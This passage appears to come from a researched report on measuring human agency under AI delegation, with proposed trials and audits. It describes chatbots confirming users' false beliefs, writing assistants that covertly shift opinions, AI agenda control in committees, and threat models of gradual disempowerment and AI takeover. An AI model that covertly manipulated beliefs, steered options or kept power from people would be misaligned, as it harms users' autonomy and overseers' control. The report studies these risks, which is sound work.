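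A system can predict what people choose without finding out what they value. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so no one who maximises expected utility would have both preferences. An AI that copies both choices would match the person each time, although the person might want to change one of them after noticing the conflict. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose, as when someone plans to save money and then spends it.

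The remaining standard is what people choose after reflecting with enough time and full information. This comes closest to what matching someone's values means, but it takes a lot of time and effort to apply, and reflection has no natural end. A person might pick one flat after an evening's thought and another after a month's. Someone also has to decide what information to provide, and an AI that does this may steer the choice. Each standard fails in a different way, so a trial should use all three and examine the cases where they give different results.

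### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of this problem outside the laboratory, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and two outside colleagues. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
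- their actions don't fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might instead pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might know the facts and want to save the forest, but lack time and let the chatbot draft her public comment, then submit it even though it fails to express her position. In that last case, she could still have written the comment herself.

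On this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

But the exception may be broader than it seems. People often find out what they care about by choosing. Someone viewing flats may discover on the sixth that she can't stand a dark kitchen. If an agent does all the viewing, she may lose practice at working out what she wants, a skill the definition includes. The definition also describes a person's situation at one time, so it would leave out a lost skill that does no harm until the system fails or its maker changes the terms.

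To find out how common these distortions are, Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured *potential* for disempowerment, rating each kind of disempowerment potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions. Whether the user is harmed depends on what they then believe or do. A doctor also greatly influences what patients believe and which drugs they get, but this disempowers patients only if the doctor's actions depart from what the patients consider their own interests.

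Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, the most common topic. Typically, the chatbot confirmed a suspicion when the user asked it to, rather than inventing a falsehood, and the user then built on that confirmation.

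Signs of harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no conversations in which someone had clearly adopted value judgements that were not their own.

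These figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. This is a serious weakness of regret as a standard, since it misses the people whose beliefs the system has changed most. The figures for potential don't solve this problem, because many of the 8% may have asked for a script, read it carefully and found that it expressed exactly what they meant.

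The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the personal topics where it was most common, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. As chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people rate a conversation to complain about one, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

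Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether choices match users' values, and a company that trained a chatbot to maximise them might make the problem worse. But the ratings can't show that users preferred being misled, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

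The study's main limitation is that it examined each conversation in isolation, so it could not distinguish someone who asks a chatbot about one argument with a partner from someone who has asked about every argument for a year. All the conversations also came from one company's product, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it on any sample in which fewer than 5% of conversations were severe.

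### Does following advice make people better off?

A randomised trial can follow people after they talk to an AI. The UK AI Security Institute ran one with 2,302 British adults, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies.

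Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Over 60% still followed advice that would have serious or lasting consequences, so people didn't become more cautious when more was at stake.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference in well-being. People who followed the advice reported greater gains in well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

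The trial shows that a single conversation can influence what people say they have done, but nobody checked whether they had done it. It doesn't show whether the advice fitted their values. Measuring their well-being wouldn't settle that, because, as Sen pointed out, people also have goals beyond their own well-being. The hobby group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either group would have fared without one.

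### A blind test of delegated choices

An experimenter could test value match with an agent that buys people's groceries for six months. Groceries are useful because they involve many small choices that people soon forget making, and some of those choices, such as whether to buy free-range eggs, involve values as well as taste. The procedure would be:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, everyone rates how much price, health, animal welfare and other considerations matter to them. They also choose between products, with plenty of time, and repeat some of these choices a week later to show how often they agree with themselves.
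2. The experimenter randomly assigns people to a group with the agent or a group without it. In the agent group, a coin toss settles who picks each product, the person or the agent.
3. The experimenter saves the full list of products on sale each time, including those the agent didn't show.
4. The next day, people in the agent group see each chosen product beside the alternatives, with no sign of who picked it. They either keep it or replace it.
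5. Six weeks later, they judge the same products again, using the prices and labels from the day of purchase.
6. They guess who picked each product. Only then does the experimenter reveal the answer and ask whether they minded not being consulted.

A coin toss decides which choices are delegated because people would otherwise keep the ones they care about, hand over the dull ones, and find little to object to in the agent's picks. Using the original prices prevents a later discount from making a sensible purchase look foolish. The question about being consulted comes last so that regret about delegating doesn't affect how people judge the products.

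Suppose people reject these shares of the products:

| | Next day | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Products they picked | 8% | 15% |
| Products the agent picked | 10% | 27% |

After six weeks, people reject 27% of the agent's choices, but they also reject 15% of their own. The difference of 12 percentage points is the loss in how well choices match people's values. A survey given only on the next day would have shown a loss of 2 points.

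The next-day judgement is the less trustworthy of the two, because people will remember many of their own picks and may defend them. The test was not really blind if people's guesses about who picked each product are right much more than half the time. With written work, people would recognise their own sentences even after six weeks, so experimenters could instead ask outside readers, as Röttger and colleagues did, to estimate the writer's opinion from each text. Comparing those estimates with the rating the writer gave at the start would show which text came closer to the writer's opinion.

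### When the system changes what people want

This procedure would fail if six months with the agent changed what people value. They would then judge its choices by standards it had helped form, so they would reject few of its choices.

Several experiments suggest that AI writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift, which most participants were unaware of, and reported it in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal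 Issues*. Warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with AI suggestions stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. Similarly, a shopper who approves groceries an AI agent has picked may stop asking what she wants for dinner and start asking whether anything is wrong with the agent's choice.

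A trial can detect such a change the same way it would detect a change in the control premium, by comparing people with and without the agent before and after the trial. If the importance people give to animal welfare falls by 20 points out of 100 among those whose agent favours cheap products, and by 4 points among those who shop for themselves, the agent accounts for 16 points. *Tailored to you*, a study of relationship advice by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), shows why a trial needs a group without the agent. Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot that either did or didn't use personal information about them. Their views of the chatbot changed, mostly because they used it repeatedly rather than because it used their information. But everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show how attitudes would have changed without one.

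People in the comparison group can also act as judges. At the start, the experimenter would pair people with similar values and randomly give the agent to one person in each pair. After six months, the partner without the agent would judge the agent's purchases blind. If agent users reject 15% of these purchases and their partners reject 30%, the users' standards may have moved towards the agent's. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because partners' grocery preferences differ. The partners should therefore also judge products that the agent users chose before the trial, to show how much each pair disagreed from the start.

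A comparison group can show that the agent changed people's values, but not whether the change was bad. An agent that explains how farms keep hens might lead its owner to care more about animal welfare for good reasons. Researchers can investigate this by giving two groups agents that lean in opposite directions, as Jakesch and colleagues did with their writing assistants. If both groups end up caring more about animal welfare, they may have learnt something that either agent would have taught them. If each group moves towards its own agent's leaning, their final values depend on which agent they happened to get.

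An experimenter who does this is trying to change what people value, and Williams-Ceci's results suggest that explaining the experiment afterwards may not undo the effect. The leanings should therefore be harmless, such as a preference for Italian over Thai food.

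## Measuring who holds decision power in a group

The tests so far follow one person at a time, but a group can lose power that none of its members would miss. Take the five-person residents' committee again. Before each meeting the members read a contractor's offer, and anyone who reads it has a 60% chance of spotting a hidden flaw and warning the others. Then an agent offers to do the reading and recommend how to vote. If the members' chances are independent, the committee's own chance of spotting the flaw falls like this:

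| Members who still read the offer | Chance that at least one spots the flaw |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first member to stop reading saves an evening and lowers the committee's chance by about two percentage points, so stopping seems worthwhile. The last to stop lowers it by 60 points, but may believe the other four are still reading. Testing members individually would reveal little wrong, because each could still judge an offer without the agent and may be happy with the contractors it recommends.

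*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that individually reasonable delegations can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a related loss. They assume that good decisions need both knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. People maintain the shared knowledge by learning things for themselves, and accurate AI gives them less reason to do so. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, but with very accurate agents the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain. This result is theoretical, but it shows how people can each benefit from delegating and still end up worse off because others delegate too.

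### Counting coalitions

A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle an outcome whatever the others do. It is *minimal* if it needs every member to do so. Under majority rule, four members of the five-person residents' committee are decisive but not minimal, because three would be enough. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

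*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) builds on these ideas from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual choices into joint ones. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. It also describes three ways people can lose power. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

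Suppose AI systems replace the committee's members one by one:

| AI members, out of five | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the people can still win alone, but only if all three agree. With three AI members, the people can no longer win alone, but the AI members can. The committee always has ten minimal winning coalitions of three members, so an auditor who recorded only their number and size would see no change.

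If people leave and nobody replaces them, the opposite happens. When a committee shrinks from three people to one, it goes from three minimal coalitions of two to a single coalition of one. The number and size of the coalitions both fall, but their members are all still human. An auditor therefore needs all three metrics, because each can miss a change that another detects.

The table also treats every member as separate, which is doubtful when two AI members run on the same model. If they always vote alike, they need only one of the three people to form a majority. The number of minimal coalitions then falls from ten to four: the AI pair with any one person, or all three people together. If each person's vote were a coin toss, the pair would be on the winning side 87.5% of the time and each person 62.5% of the time. An auditor should therefore test whether AI members vote together before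 counting them separately.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Whether a committee complies would depend on how the rule is worded. The committee with two AI members satisfies a rule that every decisive coalition must include a person, but not a rule that people must outnumber AI systems in each one, because three of its ten minimal coalitions consist of two AI members and one person.

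### One coalition that decides everything

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The residents' committee reached this state for one choice when it signed the contract that left the treasurer in sole charge of the agent's settings.

One member can end up deciding everything in a group without any AI. Suppose the committee sorts repairs into "now", "this year" and "later", and each category must contain at least one job. The members want a rule that always gives an answer, follows them whenever they all agree, and classifies each job only by how they classified that job. Under any such rule, one member's classification always prevails. This follows from a theorem that Maniquet and Mongin proved in 2016 and that *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) extends. A single decisive member therefore isn't in itself a sign that AI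 has taken over, and an auditor has to find out who that member is.

Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as a point of irreversibility. Concentration alone doesn't establish that, since a sole owner who decides everything in a firm can appoint a board at any time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect the loss to last, none of which the coalition count measures: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from many connected decisions would be costly and complex. If nobody remembers how to do the work, an organisation can lose the power to reverse course long before only one coalition remains.

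### Deciding what reaches the vote

Agenda control is harder to detect because the voting rule need not change at all. Suppose all five committee members are human and they rank three contractors as follows:

| Number of members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ash | Birch | Cole |
| 2 | Birch | Cole | Ash |
| 1 | Cole | Ash | Birch |

When a five-member committee compares three contractors in pairs, Ash beats Birch by 3 to 2, Birch beats Cole by 4 to 1, and Cole beats Ash by 3 to 2. An agent that chooses which two contractors go to the vote can therefore make any of the three win, even though it has no vote, the members vote honestly, and the committee's ten minimal winning coalitions still consist entirely of humans.

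Majority preferences don't always form a cycle like this. If a majority prefers Birch to each of the others, the agent can stop Birch from winning only by leaving it off the list. But if the agent does that, the members may never learn that Birch made an offer, which is why Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle of the three.

The count misses the agent's power because it covers only the final vote. To choose a contractor, a coalition has to get the contractor onto the list and then outvote the other members. If only the agent can add names, the number of all-human coalitions that can choose a contractor the agent leaves out is zero. Letting any three members add a name would restore all ten coalitions, at least formally.

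An experiment can measure how much the shortlist matters in practice. The agent prepares a shortlist for each contract, and a coin toss determines whether the committee sees the shortlist or the full list. If the committee picks a contractor who wasn't on the shortlist in 30% of the full-list meetings, the shortlist would have ruled out its choice in those cases. Some of those choices may be mistakes, since long lists can overwhelm people. To check, the experimenter could have the members compare the chosen contractor with the best one on the shortlist, without knowing which was which.

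### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Coalition counts assume that whoever holds the votes gets obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) question this assumption. They describe *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. They argue mainly that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work, institutions lose less by ignoring people.

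*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes how industry brought large numbers of workers together in cities, which made strikes and protests more powerful, and how modern states came to rely on mass taxation and on citizens' willingness to fight. Both changes made ordinary people harder to ignore. The essay acknowledges that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted.

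A strike lets a coalition block decisions, though this power appears in no voting rule. Suppose a city has 500 delivery drivers, and any 400 of them can empty the shops by stopping work. The council has to take their views seriously even if no driver sits on it. Once self-driving vans replace them, the drivers lose that power, even though no law or council vote has changed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument. In their account, AI replaces people in economic decisions as well as in jobs, AI-generated content changes the culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have no real part. Losing power in one area can then make it harder for people to resist losing it in another.

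One reply is that people could still live on income from their property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Assadi considers a future in which AI systems don't hire people for anything. He argues that people could live entirely on property income, because AI systems with property of their own would have reason to keep ownership secure, since taking what belongs to humans might disrupt capital markets in general.

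Ownership would protect people's incomes better than their power. Someone with shares in a thousand companies collects dividends from all of them but influences almost none. People who own nothing would need state support. Property owners would also depend more on the state, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while someone who lives on investments and can't find work may lose everything at once. So ownership answers the economic part of the argument only if courts and governments keep protecting people they no longer need.

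Some critics reply that people would notice and fight back politically. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people organise against technologies, and others organise against them in turn. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge.

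Poland's job-centre software supports this reply, since campaigners, auditors and the Constitutional Court brought it to an end. Public opinion might support it too, as 65.8% of respondents to a Collective Intelligence Project survey said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people. But the Polish software left a paper trail, and the people who defeated it didn't rely on it for their own work. Defeating it might have been harder if the auditors and the court had been using similar systems. Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that people would lose decision power without resisting, but it doesn't establish that resistance would succeed.

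*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that if AI systems reliably pursue what people want and are wiser than people, delegating could increase people's effective control, and refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. AI might also bring more people into collective decisions. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77.2% said that a personal AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part. Because the survey measures only what people expect to do, a trial could check whether they do take part.

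These positions lead to different predictions about what happens when an institution needs fewer people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it should become less responsive even though votes and laws stay the same. Researchers could follow public agencies that automate at different times and record how often, and how quickly, complaints, petitions and court rulings change what each agency does. If one agency after another becomes less responsive after automating, but those yet to automate do not, that would support the dependence argument. If agencies carry out court rulings and new ministers' instructions as fully as before, then votes and law are keeping them responsive.

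The best way to test the effect of ownership is to compare firms that have automated to a similar degree but differ in how many shares their workers hold. If workers with shares keep their influence after the firm stops needing their labour, ownership can replace the firm's dependence on them as a source of influence. If they collect dividends but management stops consulting them, ownership has replaced only their wages. Firms don't share ownership at random, and those that do share it may have treated their workers better from the start, so researchers would need several years of records from before the automation.

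### An audit of decision power

An organisation can start by examining its own decisions. RAND is developing *agency audits* to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles, and watching how these change over time. Override rates mean little without error rates, as the Polish clerks showed, but no test of a single task can measure the range of decisions an AI handles.

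The residents' committee might keep a record like this:

| Decision | Who can put options forward | Who can settle it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Any member | Any three members | Any three members |
| Contractor | Agent | Treasurer, through the agent's settings | Nobody else |
| Emergency repairs | Agent | Agent, if nobody objects | Any member, within ten minutes |

The record identifies roles as well as distinguishing people from machines, because delegation can shift power from one person to another. An auditor who looked only at whether humans or AI systems decided might classify the contractor decision as under human control and miss the shift in power from the treasurer's four colleagues to the treasurer. Similarly, if an AI votes exactly as its owner instructs, the auditor should count that vote as the owner's.

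The committee should fill in the same table every year, from a list of decisions it fixes in advance. Otherwise it could improve its score by adding trivial decisions that people still make. It should also report how much money each decision involves and how many residents it affects, because people could keep control of 90 decisions out of 100 and still lose control of the budget. Moon and Boudreaux likewise recommend tracking the human membership of decisive coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own.

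A record of formal powers can still hide deference. If all five members vote as the agent recommends, the committee keeps its ten all-human coalitions, but the agent has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. British monarchs still give formal assent to every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708. (They didn't lose that power quietly, since Parliament had fought a civil war against one king and replaced another.)

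An experimenter can measure deference by varying the recommendation at random. In practice meetings, the committee chooses between two contractors with similar offers, and the agent recommends one or the other on the toss of a coin. The agent's influence is

share who choose Ash when it recommends Ash − share who choose Ash when it recommends Birch

where the shares are of committees or of repeated meetings. If the figures are 85% and 25%, the recommendation changes the result in at least 60% of cases. With offers of similar quality, following the agent does no harm, so the experimenter should repeat the test with one offer that contains a serious flaw. A committee that follows the agent on close calls and rejects the flawed offer still has effective control. If the members miss the flaw together, the experimenter can ask each of them privately who they thought had read the offer.

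Usage figures can't replace these tests, because a committee that asks an agent to explain every clause may use it more than one that approves its recommendations without question. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones, and suggests adding interviews and other social research.

The last thing to measure is whether people could take a decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess their capacity to take decisions back, and the most direct way is a rehearsal. Once a year, the organisation picks a delegated decision at random, switches the system off for that decision, and times how long people take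 to return to their earlier standard.

This differs from a withdrawal test because skilled people may still be unable to act. The contract might forbid them to suspend the agent, the supplier might hold the records they need, or some of the staff who used to do the work may have left. Suppose a housing association takes three weeks to resume ordering boiler repairs by hand, and tenants can manage without heating for two days. Its managers have the right to switch the agent off, but they could not use it in January without leaving some tenants unheated for too long. To shorten the delay, they can keep a backup supplier, hold their own copy of the records, or leave a tenth of the repairs to people all year round. They can then check at the next rehearsal whether staff can resume ordering within two days.

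## Designing a trial that could settle the question

Suppose a bank plans to hand its small-business lending to an AI system and first wants to know how this would affect its loan officers. The bank and its figures are hypothetical. A trial there could run all the tests for individuals on the same officers, so researchers could see whether those who lose one kind of agency also lose the others, and what the bank gains in return.

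The trial compares four arrangements, or *arms*: no system, advice, a veto and full delegation. With a veto, officers have until the end of the day to overrule a decision. With full delegation, they only collect the documents and explain the result to the applicant.

A lottery assigns each branch, with its 20 officers, to one of the four arms. The three arms with a system all use the same one, and officers who make or review decisions get the same time for each application. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why time matters with an experiment in which 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, an AI could advise them, comment on their own plans, or make moves for them as a delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took about ten of those to respond, which left less time to consider its advice. The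 delegate's moves needed no such consideration, so time pressure may explain part of its better results.

Most of the measurements use archived applications, which the researchers mix in with each week's real ones. The bank knows whether these borrowers repaid, and an error planted in an old file can't harm an applicant. But the archive covers only people who got a loan, and nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. The bank could fill this gap by granting a few hundred small loans at random, though some of these borrowers would default.

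Repayment is also an incomplete standard because, as *Managers versus Machines* (2022) points out, a bank may have goals besides minimising defaults. Before the trial, senior lenders should therefore mark each archived application "accept" or "refuse" based on all the bank's goals.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | All officers take an unaided test, rate their felt control and describe what they value in a lending decision |
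| 1–12 | Each branch works under its own arrangement, and the researchers repeat the main measurements in months 3, 6 and 12 |
| 13 | The bank removes the system, and all officers take a new unaided test |
| 14 | Half of the branches in each arm retrain on practice files, while head office decides the other half's loans |
| 15 | All officers take a third unaided test |

### Hypotheses that can fail

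*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends choosing a single primary outcome before a trial begins, or a combined score with justified weights. This trial needs four primary outcomes, because a combined score could hide a loss of effective control. If felt control rose by the same amount, the average would not change.

| Sense of agency | Primary outcome | What the erosion claim predicts |
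|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Officers' ratings of how far they caused ten recent decisions, with the same mix of good and bad results in every arm | Lower with full delegation than with no system |
| Independent capacity | Score on the unaided test in month 13 | Lower after full delegation than after no system |
| Effective control | Share of correct final decisions on files where the researchers made the system's output wrong | Lower with a veto than with no system |
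| Value match | Share of decisions that officers would change in a blind review weeks later | Higher with full delegation than with no system |

The researchers also record the share of all archived applications that each arm decides correctly. They test effective control in the veto arm because full delegation removes it by design, so a fall in the full-delegation arm would be uninformative. To measure collective decision power, they need a separate record of who can change the bank's lending rules. A single bank has too few groups with that power for a statistical test.

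Each prediction can succeed, fail or remain undecided. It succeeds if the data show a loss and can't rule out one large enough to matter. It fails if the data rule out a loss large enough to matter, even if they show a smaller one. It remains undecided if the data are compatible with both no loss and one large enough to matter.

The trial can also test the rival claim that delegation enlarges agency. At the start, officers write down what they hope to achieve that year, such as visiting more local firms. In month 12, assessors score the results without knowing which arm each officer was in. The claim fails if officers with the system achieve no more of their goals than officers without it.

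To test whether agency has moved to a higher level, the researchers give 100 archived applications to officers who have used the system and let them choose whether to hand each one over to the system. Officers learn the results after every ten applications. For a random half of the officers, the researchers secretly make the system less accurate than the officers are. If these officers hand over as many applications as the other half, they no longer control whether they delegate.

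### How small a loss would matter?

A trial cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, only that it is too small to matter, so researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as too small. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. The smallest change that matters is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better rather than the same.

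Lending has no such established threshold. Suppose officers' test scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 8 points. A loss of 0.20 standard deviations is 1.6 points, so an officer who decides 500 applications a year alone would make eight more mistakes. A loss of 0.10 would mean four more. If the officer decides alone only during outages, 5% of the time, even the larger loss adds less than one mistake every two years. But the loss may matter more if the bank needs the officers' skill to judge a rival's system.

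The people affected should therefore choose the threshold, and the researchers should publish it before any results arrive. Otherwise the bank could call a loss trivial after seeing how large it was. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used 0.10 standard deviations for lack of a better basis. The loan trial can start from the same figure, but it is only a convention, and smaller losses may still be harmful.

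A reasonable target is for the trial to be able to detect a loss of 0.20 standard deviations. In the corrected fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI for about 15 minutes scored that much lower without it than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). A year of delegation might cause a larger loss, or a smaller one if officers adapt.

### How many branches?

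To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 393

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size (80% power). The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. The effect size is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

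This formula assumes that everyone's result is independent. Officers in one branch share a manager and a local economy, so the twentieth officer adds less information than the first. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as the share of all variation that comes from differences between branches. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain how to allow for it by multiplying the sample by a *design effect*:

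1 + (n − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

Here n is the number of people per branch and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The trial therefore needs about 767 officers in each arm, which requires 39 branches per arm, or 156 branches and 3,120 officers in total.

Showing that any effect is small takes many more people. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out formally. One test has to rule out a loss of 0.10 or more, and the other a gain of 0.10 or more. If the true difference is zero, the number needed in each group is

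m = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,713

The 1.645 is the 5% cut-off for a test in one direction. The 1.282 gives each test a 90% chance of success, so that both succeed 80% of the time. The equivalence formula in Rutterford and colleagues' article uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 and gives 1,237 people. With that many, both tests succeed only 60% of the time. But 1,237 is enough for a bank that wants to rule out a loss and doesn't need to rule out a gain.

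| Aim | People per arm, if independent | People per arm, in branches of 20 | Branches per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.20 | 393 | 767 | 39 |
| Rule out a loss of 0.10 or more | 1,237 | 2,413 | 121 |
| Rule out a loss or gain of 0.10 or more | 1,713 | 3,340 | 167 |

The trial with 39 branches per arm could therefore detect a loss of 0.20 but couldn't rule out a loss of 0.10. Even if two arms had identical average scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.14. Readers could easily mistake such a result for evidence of no loss, as they could with Liu and colleagues' result for skipped problems. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval included an increase of 0.26 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect Liu and colleagues found on scores.

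Four arms of 167 branches would require 668 branches, and few banks have that many. Several banks could pool their branches, or one large bank could drop the advice and veto arms and compare only full delegation with no system, which would require 334 branches.

The figure of 39 is also sensitive to its assumptions:

| Change | Branches per arm needed to detect 0.20 |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.037 | 34 |
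| Intraclass correlation of 0.10 | 57 |
| 40 officers in each branch | 29 |
| Branch sizes vary, with a standard deviation of half the average | 44 |
| A fifth of officers leave, spread evenly across branches | 43 |
| Branches' average scores before and after correlate at 0.6 | 25 |

The clustering figure of 0.037 comes from *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care*, which took it from a study of Italian public servants. Nobody knows whether loan officers' test scores cluster to the same degree, so the bank should first estimate the figure from its own records. Doubling the number of officers per branch reduces the number of branches needed by only ten but adds almost 400 officers to each arm.

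The last row shows the benefit of testing everyone before the trial starts. If the researchers know that a branch was already strong, they can remove that advantage from its final score. In this example, doing so reduces the required sample by more than dropout and uneven branch sizes together increase it.

A larger trial may still be justified. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that effects in replications of social and behavioural science research are typically less than half as large as in the original studies. If the true loss is 0.10 rather than 0.20, a trial with 39 branches per arm would probably miss it.

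### People who ignore their assignment

People with access to a system may not use it. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games, between 28% and 38% of players never used the AI to make a proposal, depending on the arrangement. *Managers versus Machines* describes an earlier study by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, in which most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's analysis. Officers in the advice arm may likewise ignore the advice and keep their skills for that reason.

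As with the grocery shoppers who refused an agent, the main analysis should count these officers in the arm the lottery gave them. The researchers can also estimate the effect on people who used the system by dividing the overall effect by the share who did. For the delegate in Zhu and colleagues' games, access raised players' gains by 0.028 of the maximum possible, and 64.6% used it, so

0.028 ÷ 0.646 = 0.043

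This calculation assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use the system. That assumption was doubtful in the games, where even trades that players proposed without AI created more value when a delegate was available. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes benefits from other players' delegation. In a bank, an officer who never opens the system may still learn from colleagues who do.

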